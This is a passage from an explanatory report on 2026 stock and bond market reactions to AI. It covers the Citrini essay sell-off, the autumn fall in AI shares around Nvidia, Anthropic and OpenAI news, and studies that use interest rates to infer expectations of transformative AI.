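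Investors may have learnt something from the essay even though it contained no new data. Probably few Visa shareholders had thought about whether a shopping agent would pay by card. Working out what known facts imply takes effort, so investors can reasonably change their first-order beliefs after reading someone else's reasoning.

Other evidence fits this reading less well. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged on Monday and briefly rose, even though the essay had been online since Sunday. Chip shares were down around midday, when Sosnick was writing. In Citrini's story, Nvidia is still reporting record revenue well into the crisis, so investors who found the essay convincing had a reason to buy chip shares, or at least to keep them.

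The essay could instead have prompted investors to sell at the same time, as uninformative events do in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. Sosnick, the chief strategist of a large broker, had never heard of Citrini before that day and relied on news articles about its essay. Someone in that position learns little about AI but learns that other investors are worried. By naming vulnerable companies, the essay also suggested which shares other readers would sell first. This explanation would fit the card companies as well as the first explanation does.

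As with DeepSeek, the price falls alone can't show which motive the sellers had.

Much of the fall in the index was probably a coincidence, given the tariffs, the COBOL news and a decline in software stocks that was already months old. Rising interest rates don't explain it, because the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.09% to 4.03% that day.

For the sell-off as a whole, first-order fear is enough to explain a large fall, even though Chessum notes that most software companies had met or beaten analysts' expectations. Suppose a company's profits grow by 4% a year and investors discount them at 8%. About 83% of its value then comes from profits more than five years away. An investor who sees a 30% chance that AI will wipe out those later profits should pay about 25% less for the shares, however good the latest quarter was. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs similarly told Singh and Ahmed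 that near-term results would often be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk".

Some selling did lead to more selling. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Ford and Reinicke that falling prices create momentum "and then other people sell". But people can sell when prices fall without thinking about anyone else's beliefs. Some trade by rules based on price trends, and market participants told Reuters that investors who had borrowed to buy shares were having to sell quickly.

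### Economists' replies

The most detailed rebuttal came from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight pointed out that job adverts for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. These figures are useful evidence about early 2026, but they can't refute the scenario, in which these adverts fall sharply at the end of the year.

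Flight also argued that adoption would be slower than Citrini imagined. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. Replacing office workers on a large scale would also take far more computing power than companies use now. Rising demand would push up the price of computing, and companies would stop automating any task where it cost more than a worker.

The strongest objection is that the money cut from wages goes to other people, who can spend it. Citrini's example company cuts its wage bill by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI. The other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who gain spend less than the workers did. If the workers had spent $27 million of their wages and those who gain spend $20 million, demand drops by $7 million, not $30 million. Flight concluded that the scenario needs wages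 to collapse and owners of capital to spend nothing. That overstates the requirement, since a slump needs only a large enough gap between the two groups' spending, but Citrini's writers never show that the gap would be large enough.

Governments could also close the gap. A LessWrong post, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, asks why the Federal Reserve couldn't create money and hand it out. The Citrini report says that interest-rate cuts and bond purchases would not help people whose skills have lost their value, and in its scenario politicians argue over direct payments for too long. The depth of the crisis therefore depends on how quickly politicians act as well as on how quickly AI advances.

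Some commentators found partial support for Citrini in history. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks a similar pause began in Britain and America in the early 1970s. These periods make it more plausible that workers would miss out on the gains from AI, but output kept growing in both, so neither is a precedent for a collapse in demand.

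### A slow recovery

The wider market lost little in February. The S&P 500 fell 0.9% over the month, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026), slightly less than it fell on 23 February alone.

Software shares took much longer to recover. Salesforce, down about 30% for the year in mid-February, was down roughly 43% by 22 June, according to StockStory's *nCino, JFrog, and Guidewire Software Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026). The week before, shares in the large consulting firm Accenture had fallen nearly 20% in a day after it cut its growth forecast and said that AI was reducing demand for traditional IT services, the kind of damage investors had feared in February. Yet by 6 October, American software shares as a group had reached their highest level of 2026 as expected earnings rose and fears of AI eased, Sunil (2026) reports in *US software stocks hit 2026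 highs as AI disruption fears fade*.

If investors had sold in February mainly to get out before each other, prices should have bounced back within days or weeks, once the rush was over. A slump that lasts for months and ends as profit forecasts improve is more consistent with investors being unsure about software companies' future and slowly becoming less worried. The recovery doesn't show that the fear was foolish, because software companies could have adapted to a real threat.

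### When stronger AI lowers share prices

In the DeepSeek sell-off, investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, whereas in February 2026 they feared that it would do too much of other companies' work. This second fear can hurt some shares and help others. On 12 February, when AppLovin lost a fifth of its value, the data-centre company Equinix rose 10.4% after forecasting strong demand.

Fear of AI, as well as optimism about it, may raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models people who might lose their income to a sudden leap in AI and buy AI shares as partial insurance. With a 1% chance of such a leap, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares do.

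Strong AI could also make its own development harder to fund. Choe quotes strategists at the bank UBS, who expected AI to cause more defaults among weaker borrowers, which could make loans more expensive even for the technology companies that borrow to build data centres. They thought that in a less likely but more damaging case, this could undercut "the AI boom itself".

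## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, investors sold shares in the companies that build AI, after selling shares in companies that AI might replace in February. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index weighted heavily towards technology, closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). By 20 November it had lost 18%, and on 4 December it was still 12% below the record. Share prices fell over those two months even though AI systems kept improving.

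### From the October record to early December

The table gives closing levels for the Nasdaq and the broader S&P 500.

| Date | Nasdaq | Below record | S&P 500 | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,600 | | 7,819 | Record closes for both indexes |
| 22 October | 26,009 | 5.8% | 7,663 | Worries about high interest rates |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% | 7,354 | Fear of limits on data centres after the midterm elections |
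| 13 November | 25,136 | 8.9% | 7,562 | Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief the day before |
| 19 November | 23,879 | 13.5% | 7,176 | Anthropic's stock-market debut |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18.1% | 6,910 | Reports that a regulator was examining Nvidia's accounting |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 12.6% | 7,297 | End of the week in which Huang returned |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% | 7,297 | OpenAI's revenue below target, Nvidia's quarterly filing late |

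The 5.5% fall on 5 November came two days after the midterm elections. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that Democratic victories would lead to tighter restrictions on building data centres. By 12 November the Nasdaq had regained about three-quarters of that day's loss, judging by the closing figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

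The following week was the worst. On the evening of Tuesday 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier and well above the roughly $109 billion analysts expected. Its shares rose at first but gave up the gain the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). On Thursday, Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest initial public offering on record. They closed 17% above the offer price of $83, but more than 90% of S&P 500 companies fell that day, as ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reports. On Friday, Nvidia lost 14%, and the S&P 500 joined the Nasdaq in a correction, a fall of more than 10% from a recent peak.

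Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and American shares had their best day since April 2025. On Wednesday the Nasdaq was down almost 4% by late morning, after new tariff proposals and more selling of AI shares (Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026)). The market recovered most of its losses by the close. The Nasdaq ended the week 6.7% higher, then fell 2.4% on Friday 4 December.

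Reports of these events give different figures partly because they describe different periods. As of 20 November, the Nasdaq had fallen 5.3% for the day, 10% for the week and 18% from its record. Reports also differ on the S&P 500's close that day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, gives 6,918.45, while Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) gives 6,910.39. Lichtenberg's article appeared 38 minutes after trading ended, so its figure was probably preliminary. Xinhua's lower figure also fits the 5.6% gain for the following week reported in Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026).

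### Better models and lower prices

In late October, OpenAI published an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 20 November, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.3%, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds without any outside force.

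Some AI companies' revenue was also growing fast. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for its next quarter, about $5 billion more than analysts expected. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It also showed an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

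Share prices already reflected high hopes, however, so even fast growth could disappoint investors. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by about 47% from the second to the third. An investor who had expected another 144% increase would have predicted about $28 billion for the third quarter. The actual $17 billion would have disappointed that investor, even though revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

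Better models also don't always bring in more money. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The response to GPT-6.2 had been muted, perhaps because customers had good alternatives or had not yet found uses for the extra ability.

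First-order beliefs easily explain the market's reaction to this news. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% in Tokyo before a report of the shortfall helped push them to a 7% loss by the close, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors had learnt something new about a company SoftBank partly owned, and they could decide to sell without guessing what other investors thought.

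### Interest rates

Government bond yields were higher when AI shares peaked than after the shares fell, although news reports that autumn often blamed the fall on high interest rates. The ten-year Treasury yield closed at 5.31% on 5 October, its highest since 2002, and the Nasdaq set a record the same day (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher despite surging Treasury yields* (2026)). By 4 December the yield was 5.02%. That drop alone would raise the present value of a payment due in ten years by about 3%. Yields also fell on the worst days for AI shares, including 5 and 20 November.

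This evidence doesn't fully rule out interest rates. When shares fall, frightened investors buy government bonds, which pushes yields down, so the sell-off may have caused the falls in yields on those days. In the University of Michigan's surveys, the inflation that American consumers expected over the next year also fell, from 4.7% in October to 3.5% in early December. Real interest rates may therefore have risen while ordinary yields fell, although consumers' one-year expectations are a poor guide to the ten years that a ten-year bond covers.

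Interest rates better explain the fall on 19 November. Minutes published the day before showed that almost all Federal Reserve officials thought an increase in December would probably be appropriate. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, and consumer and health-care companies fell furthest, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). It is not obvious why a loss of faith in AI would hurt health-care companies more than most others.

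But interest rates would have to explain the fall over the whole autumn, and two-year yields, which depend heavily on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, were about 4.8% in both early October and early December. These figures also count against the idea that a higher safe return raised the threshold at which funders leave, because safe returns were at least as high when money was pouring into AI.

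### Limits on data centres

The pattern of losses on 5 November is roughly what one would expect if investors thought companies would build fewer data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AMD fell 17.3%, Nvidia 9.3% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which pay for the data centres, lost only 2% to 4%.

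The 9.8% fall in CoreWeave's shares is harder to explain. The company buys AI chips and rents out their computing power, so restrictions on new data centres could make its existing ones more valuable. Investors may have cared more about its plans to expand, which restrictions would obstruct, or about whether it could keep borrowing.

The delay is also puzzling, because the Dow Jones index rose 3% on 4 November, the day after the elections, and AI shares crashed only on the 5th. If the results already pointed to tighter limits on the 4th, this was another case of prices falling on old news, as with DeepSeek. But close races can take days to settle, and investors may have needed time to work out what the results meant for building permits. Nobody has shown that those who sold on the 5th had understood the threat a day earlier and waited for others to notice it.

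Political limits can't explain all the later falls either. Investors may still have worried about them, and on 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. But the news about OpenAI's revenue concerned customers, not permits.

### The crisis at Nvidia

Nvidia's troubles hurt its own shares, which fell 17% between the start of the week in which Huang resigned and Tuesday 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). They fell 14% on 20 November, after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was examining Nvidia's accounting. They lost another 7.8% on 4 December, when the news site Semafor reported that the company was expected to miss the deadline for its quarterly filing.

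The scandal is less convincing as an explanation for the whole sell-off. The 5 November crash came a week before Huang resigned, and the Nasdaq rose over the week of the resignation, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*. On 20 November, Micron, Broadcom and AMD lost about as much as Nvidia. If investors had worried only about how Nvidia was run, AMD might have gained as a competitor.

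Still, the rally on the day of Huang's return suggests that the scandal mattered to other companies too. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia buys stakes in its customers and backs some of their data-centre loans. Doubts about Nvidia's accounts could therefore lead investors to doubt whether its customers could pay for the chips they had ordered. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Any lenders that relied on its backing would have a reason to reconsider their own loans. Part of the rally, though, probably came from bargain hunters after a 10% fall.

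### Negative cash flow and growing debt

The European Central Bank (ECB) found in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* that free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital spending) had turned negative during the year at most American hyperscalers, Croucher reports. These companies increasingly borrow to fill the gap, and keep some of the debt off their balance sheets. The ECB cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030, and warns that a debt-funded boom could end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy.

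Most hyperscalers now need outside money to keep building at the same pace, so a global game fits them better than it did when their profits covered construction. But they can restore their cash flow by building less, an option that a half-finished data-centre project with loans to renew doesn't have. If lenders lost confidence, a hyperscaler would therefore be more likely to slow its spending than to go bankrupt, and its suppliers would suffer most.

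Debt better explains why AI shares were vulnerable than why they fell when they did. Hyperscalers were already borrowing before November. The ECB found that their earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations, so their ability to repay had not obviously worsened.

Investors may instead have changed their minds about future borrowing. Richard Saperstein, the chief investment officer of Treasury Partners, said that investors were repricing AI shares because they expected less data-centre construction, fewer sources of finance for AI projects and slower profit growth (Xinhua's Chinese-language report of 21 November). Only the expectation about finance directly concerns other funders, and even that can be a forecast of credit conditions rather than a guess about what those funders think.

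Anthropic's share sale, which raised $81 billion, may also have drawn money away from other AI companies, as the analyst Dan Ives argued. But companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value that week. For the sale to explain the whole fall, each dollar spent on Anthropic would have had to take about $50 off the value of other shares. The sale might have added to the fall, but it probably did not cause most of it.

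### A rise and fall without a bubble

Shares in a successful new technology can rise and then crash even if investors are rational and nobody is trying to sell before anyone else. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed this in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology is. Companies use it on a small scale, and investors learn from the results. If the results are good enough, the whole economy switches to it.

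Good results push the share price up by raising expected profits, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. While only a few small companies use it, investors who spread their money widely lose little if it fails. Once everybody's income depends on it, a failure would reduce the value of the shares when investors are already poorer. They therefore demand a higher return for holding the shares, which pushes the price down.

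A simplified example uses the standard formula for a dividend that grows at a steady rate:

price = next year's dividend / (required return − expected growth)

| Stage | Expected growth | Required return | Price for a dividend of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 4% | 8% | 25 |
| Good results, still small | 5% | 8% | 33 |
| Better results, wide adoption likely | 6% | 10% | 25 |

Between the second stage and the third, investors become more optimistic about growth and the price still falls by a quarter. Nobody in the model has made a mistake or tried to guess what others think. (The numbers are invented, and the full model derives the required return from how much the technology's success affects people's consumption.)

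The crash is also unpredictable in the model. Most new technologies never spread to the whole economy, so investors can't know in advance that a particular one will. People who look back only at technologies that succeeded see prices rise and then fall, and may conclude that investors should have seen the fall coming. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in the spread of American railways from 1830 to 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005.

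Some events of the autumn fit this explanation. AI had become a risk for the whole market and even for household budgets. In the University of Michigan's November survey, respondents with the largest shareholdings reported that their finances had worsened, which the survey's director linked to the turmoil in AI shares. A higher required return could also explain why Nvidia's excellent results did not lift its share price for long.

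Other parts of the fall don't fit the model. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) reports that most American shares rose on 22 October while AI shares dragged down the index. The same thing happened on 4 December. If investors had simply demanded a higher return for bearing risk to the whole economy, most other shares should have fallen too. The news of 5 November doesn't fit either, because limits on data centres would make wide adoption of AI slower or less likely, which in the model lowers expected profits but also reduces the risk to the economy. A gradual change in how much the economy depends on AI also doesn't easily explain a 10% fall in one week and a 6.7% rise in the next.

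### Did investors lose faith in each other?

Many professionals thought the selling had little to do with AI's prospects. Bénédicte Lowe of the bank BNP Paribas called it "panic selling", and Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade said the move appeared to be "highly sentiment driven". Both were describing other people's motives, and analysts tend to talk of panic when prices fall by more than they can explain. A price chart would look the same if investors had sold because OpenAI might miss its target. The November fund manager survey found that most managers expected a hyperscaler to announce spending cuts, but it doesn't show why investors sold either.

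The price swings are the best reason to model the fall as a global game. Angeletos and Werning's model allows several prices for the same facts when prices inform funders and funders' decisions affect the company. The Nasdaq lost a tenth of its value in a week when Nvidia reported good results, then regained more than half of the loss the next week, when the main change was the return of Nvidia's former chief executive. The market may have been moving between two self-fulfilling levels, but it is equally possible that small changes in expected growth had large effects on value.

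A global game is supposed to explain why companies lose their funding, but AI companies did not lose theirs. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the middle of the worst week. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, sold $32 billion of debt, although it had to raise the yield to 8.3%, more than three percentage points above the ten-year Treasury yield. The analyst Luke Lango took this as a sign that money was running out for weaker AI borrowers such as CoreWeave. One debt sale is weak evidence, and SpaceX's lenders may have wanted a higher yield for reasons unrelated to AI. If any AI borrowers were near a threshold, they were probably smaller companies that have to renew their loans.

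A bubble-timing model explains some of what happened in October. Hedge funds were already selling technology shares overall while concentrating on a few leaders, as investors might if they thought the boom was nearly over. The election, Huang's resignation and Anthropic's debut were each events that everyone saw at the same time, so each could have given worried investors a moment to sell.

The sequence of falls fits the model poorly, however. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's version, a failed sell-off makes another crash soon afterwards less likely. The Nasdaq recovered most of its loss after 5 November, then suffered a larger fall within two weeks. On 4 December it closed only 0.5% below its 5 November level. The model does not easily explain a price that crashes, recovers and crashes again, unless investors received important new information each time. They did receive some, about Nvidia's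 accounts and later about OpenAI's revenue, but that information could have moved prices even if investors had no problem timing their sales.

The evidence therefore suggests that the falls had several causes, and that first-order news mattered more than the talk of panic implies. Fear of limits on building could explain the losses of 5 November, and the crisis at Nvidia and the shortfall at OpenAI could explain later falls. Beliefs about other investors may have made each fall larger, but the falls can be explained without them.

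### Data that would separate the explanations

Debt prices could show whether lenders feared that other lenders would leave. Researchers could compare the debts of similar AI companies, some of which must renew large loans within a year while others have secured money for several years. If lenders had simply become pessimistic about AI, the spread (the extra yield that a borrower pays over government bonds) should rise for both groups. If they feared that others would leave, it should rise much more for companies with loans to renew. Tighter credit would also hurt those companies most, so researchers would need to compare them with similar borrowers outside AI.

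The hyperscalers' next spending plans would also test the fear that the building boom was about to end. If Alphabet and Amazon keep to their plans to spend much more in 2027 and customers use the new capacity, that fear will have been wrong, though not necessarily unreasonable. If they cut spending while demand still exceeds supply, and say they can no longer borrow on good terms, a loss of confidence among funders will look like a more important cause. Cuts that follow weak sales would support the first-order explanation.

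Records of who sold and when would be the most direct evidence on bubble timing. The model predicts that investors who had thought AI shares overpriced for longest would sell first, and would do so in response to public events even if they learned nothing new about AI from them. Investors who had only just changed their minds about profits should sell mainly after news such as the OpenAI report. Brokers and regulators hold the trading records, but researchers would also need the sellers' forecasts from before the fall.

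## What bond yields say about the arrival of transformative AI

Some economists use interest rates to infer what investors expect of AI in the long run, though rates explain little of the autumn fall in AI shares. A government bond pays a fixed sum whether or not any AI company succeeds, so its price depends mostly on how much people want money later compared with money now. Transformative AI, which would greatly speed up economic growth or threaten human survival, should change that preference a lot.

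Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, the rates left after expected inflation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.) People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them far richer soon, and no reason if they expect it to kill them. With less savings available, borrowers would have to pay higher rates. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake.

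### The formula and a worked example

The argument uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much less people value something just because it comes a year later. The dislike of uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar falls in value as people get richer. If it equals 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

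Suppose people consume 100 this year and expect to consume 130 next year. If their dislike of uneven consumption is 1, a dollar next year is worth 100/130 as much to them as a dollar today, so they will lend a dollar only if they get about $1.30 back. Adding 1% for impatience brings the interest rate to 31%. With ordinary growth of 2%, the rate would be 3%. If lenders expecting 2% growth also saw a 5% chance each year that nobody would be alive to collect, they would want about 5 percentage points more, bringing the rate to about 8%.

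*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of the essay, uses the 30% growth rate as its benchmark for transformative AI. Economists usually set the parameter for people's dislike of uneven consumption between 0.5 and 5. Even at 0.5, 30% growth would give an interest rate of 16%.

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so an investor pricing a 30-year bond has to consider futures with it and without it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, by the time the bond pays, AI will have either made the investor extremely rich or killed them, so the payment will be almost worthless to them. The investor will then pay about half as much for the bond. Halving the price of a bond that makes one payment in 30 years raises its yield, the yearly return to a buyer who keeps it to the end, by about 2.4 percentage points.

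In the essay's main calculation, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year rises from 2% in the 2020s to 4% from the late 2030s. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. The resulting 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. The table shows how the increase in the rate depends on the forecast.

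| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (main calculation) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Interest rates would be similar whether people expect AI to enrich them or kill them. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. This makes bond yields a better measure than share prices of whether investors expect transformative AI, because growth might raise share prices but extinction would make shares worthless.

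The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in the essay's data had ever exceeded 5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors decisively rejected the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years and did not consider it especially likely within 30 to 50 years.

### Do real rates follow growth?

The conclusion depends on whether real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Earlier studies mostly found a weak or even negative relationship, but many estimated expected inflation from past inflation. That method fails when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, it would have put expected American inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

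Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next decade or more. They also collected professional forecasts for 89 countries, subtracted expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, and adjusted for default risk. Real rates were again higher when forecasters expected faster growth. The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, reaches the same conclusion.

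This is good evidence for ordinary growth rates. But the inflation-linked bonds go back less than 40 years, the ten-year periods overlap, and no country in the sample grew at anything like 30% a year. There is almost no direct evidence on extinction risk. The closest evidence is about individual life expectancy. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment raised theirs.

Real rates have risen since the essay appeared. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. The increase since 2022 is about what a 20% chance of transformative AI within 20 years would produce in the essay's model. But Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic probably came from central banks' fight against inflation,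 and borrowing for data centres has probably added to it.

Halperin therefore treats interest rates as a rough check. They are evidence against growth of 10% or 30% in the near future, but could hardly show whether investors expect 5% growth, which would still be faster than growth in the late 1990s.

### When faster growth would not raise rates

Rates can fall if AI makes the future riskier as well as richer. Suppose people think their income is equally likely to triple or to halve. Their income would rise by 75% on average, but an extra dollar would be worth a third as much to them in the good case and twice as much in the bad one, which averages about 17% more than today. They would therefore want to save more, which would push rates down.

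Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss a related point by the economist Philip Trammell. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become. For example, someone who expects a treatment that adds decades of healthy life has good reason to save for it, and such saving could keep rates low. Rates would also stay low if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, since growth that lifts everyone would leave them no more satisfied. In both cases, extinction risk would still raise rates.

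A low real interest rate is evidence against explosive growth only if that growth would make an extra dollar less valuable to bond buyers.

### Yields around 30 model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how yields change when investors learn something about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

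Yields on American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A 0.1-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment 20 years from now by about 2%. The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. For example, the evaluation group METR received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

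More than half of the releases came in 2025, often within weeks of each other. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that attributes each day's change in yields jointly to all the releases close to it. They then checked in two ways whether chance could explain the falls:

- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much around these as around the real ones.
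- **Shifted yields.** They kept the release dates but moved the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, but it requires dropping the releases after early July 2025.

They also used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13.

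The table gives the probability of seeing yield changes at least as large as those observed if releases had no connection with yields. The probabilities are corrected for testing many bonds at once, and small ones are evidence of a connection.

| Test and period on each side of the release | All 30 releases | 17 releases, forecast moved earlier | 13 releases, forecast moved later |
|---|---|---|---|
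| Random dates, 15 trading days | 3.9% | 0.7% | 98% |
| Random dates, 30 trading days | 13% | 4.0% | 74% |
| Shifted yields, 15 trading days | 8.0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Shifted yields, 30 trading days | 15% | 12% | 100% |

Yields fell reliably only around the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. They also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by more. This pattern was strong over 15 trading days on each side of a release (chance alone would produce one at least as strong 0.3% of the time) but not over 30 (44%).

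No single release accounts for the result, although it can lose statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of dates are removed. One of the dates, when both GPT-4 and the first Claude were released, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The falls remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. For long-term bonds, the falls were also unusually large compared with changes around Federal Reserve meetings and government bond auctions.

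The evidence is fairly strong for the three weeks on each side of a release and weaker for six. It is also surprising, because under the Ramsey rule good news about AI should raise yields.

Yields also did not rise when forecasts moved later, which is puzzling. Those releases may not have been bad news overall. Metaculus forecasters' probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040, which is a separate question, still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "later" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. Almost all of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were already nearly certain after that.

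### Lower growth, or less fear of extreme outcomes?

In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi studied only releases from 2023 and 2024. They interpreted the falls in yields with a model in which a single typical consumer sets all prices. In that model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption, or see less chance of "doom" (human extinction) or "bliss" (an end to scarcity). They nevertheless concluded that investors took transformative AI seriously, because news about it moved the price of bonds that have nothing to do with AI. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered no to the question in its title.

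The 2026 version keeps the simple model but calls its assumptions implausible, and gives much more space to other explanations. In the simple model, the average release lowers either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the declines total 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

The second total is hard to believe. The yearly chance of doom or bliss could fall by 2.93 points only if it started at least that high. By the Ramsey rule, a chance that high would have contributed more than the entire 30-year real rate at the end of 2022, which was 1.6%. A change in that chance also can't be the only cause of the bonds' gains, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in the same proportion. Long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors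 also came to expect less inflation.

Lower expected growth would be an odd response to faster AI progress, but investors could think that AI will put many people out of work, as in the Citrini report's scenario. Adding up the effects of the releases can also mislead, because it leaves out the days between them. Real rates were higher in March 2026 than at the end of 2022, so rises at other times more than offset the falls around releases.

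### Safer government debt

A government bond's yield also compensates investors for the risk that the government won't pay in full or will let inflation erode the debt. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, argues that good news about AI could reduce this risk. When the economy grows faster, the American government collects much more tax, but its spending rises only a little. Medicare costs, for example, depend mainly on how many people turn 65.

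The calculation uses rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect. An extra 0.1 points would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, and yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully took this into account (the article also gives about 1 point for the same case). Ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over 15 days around the model releases in the sample. To explain that fall on either figure, investors would have had to raise their forecast of yearly growth by only about 0.01 points per release.

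Under this explanation, yields fall when investors become more hopeful about growth, the opposite of the 2025 interpretation. It also requires much smaller changes in investors' beliefs than the simple model does. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which should have fallen if the explanation were right. Congress might also spend the windfall, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

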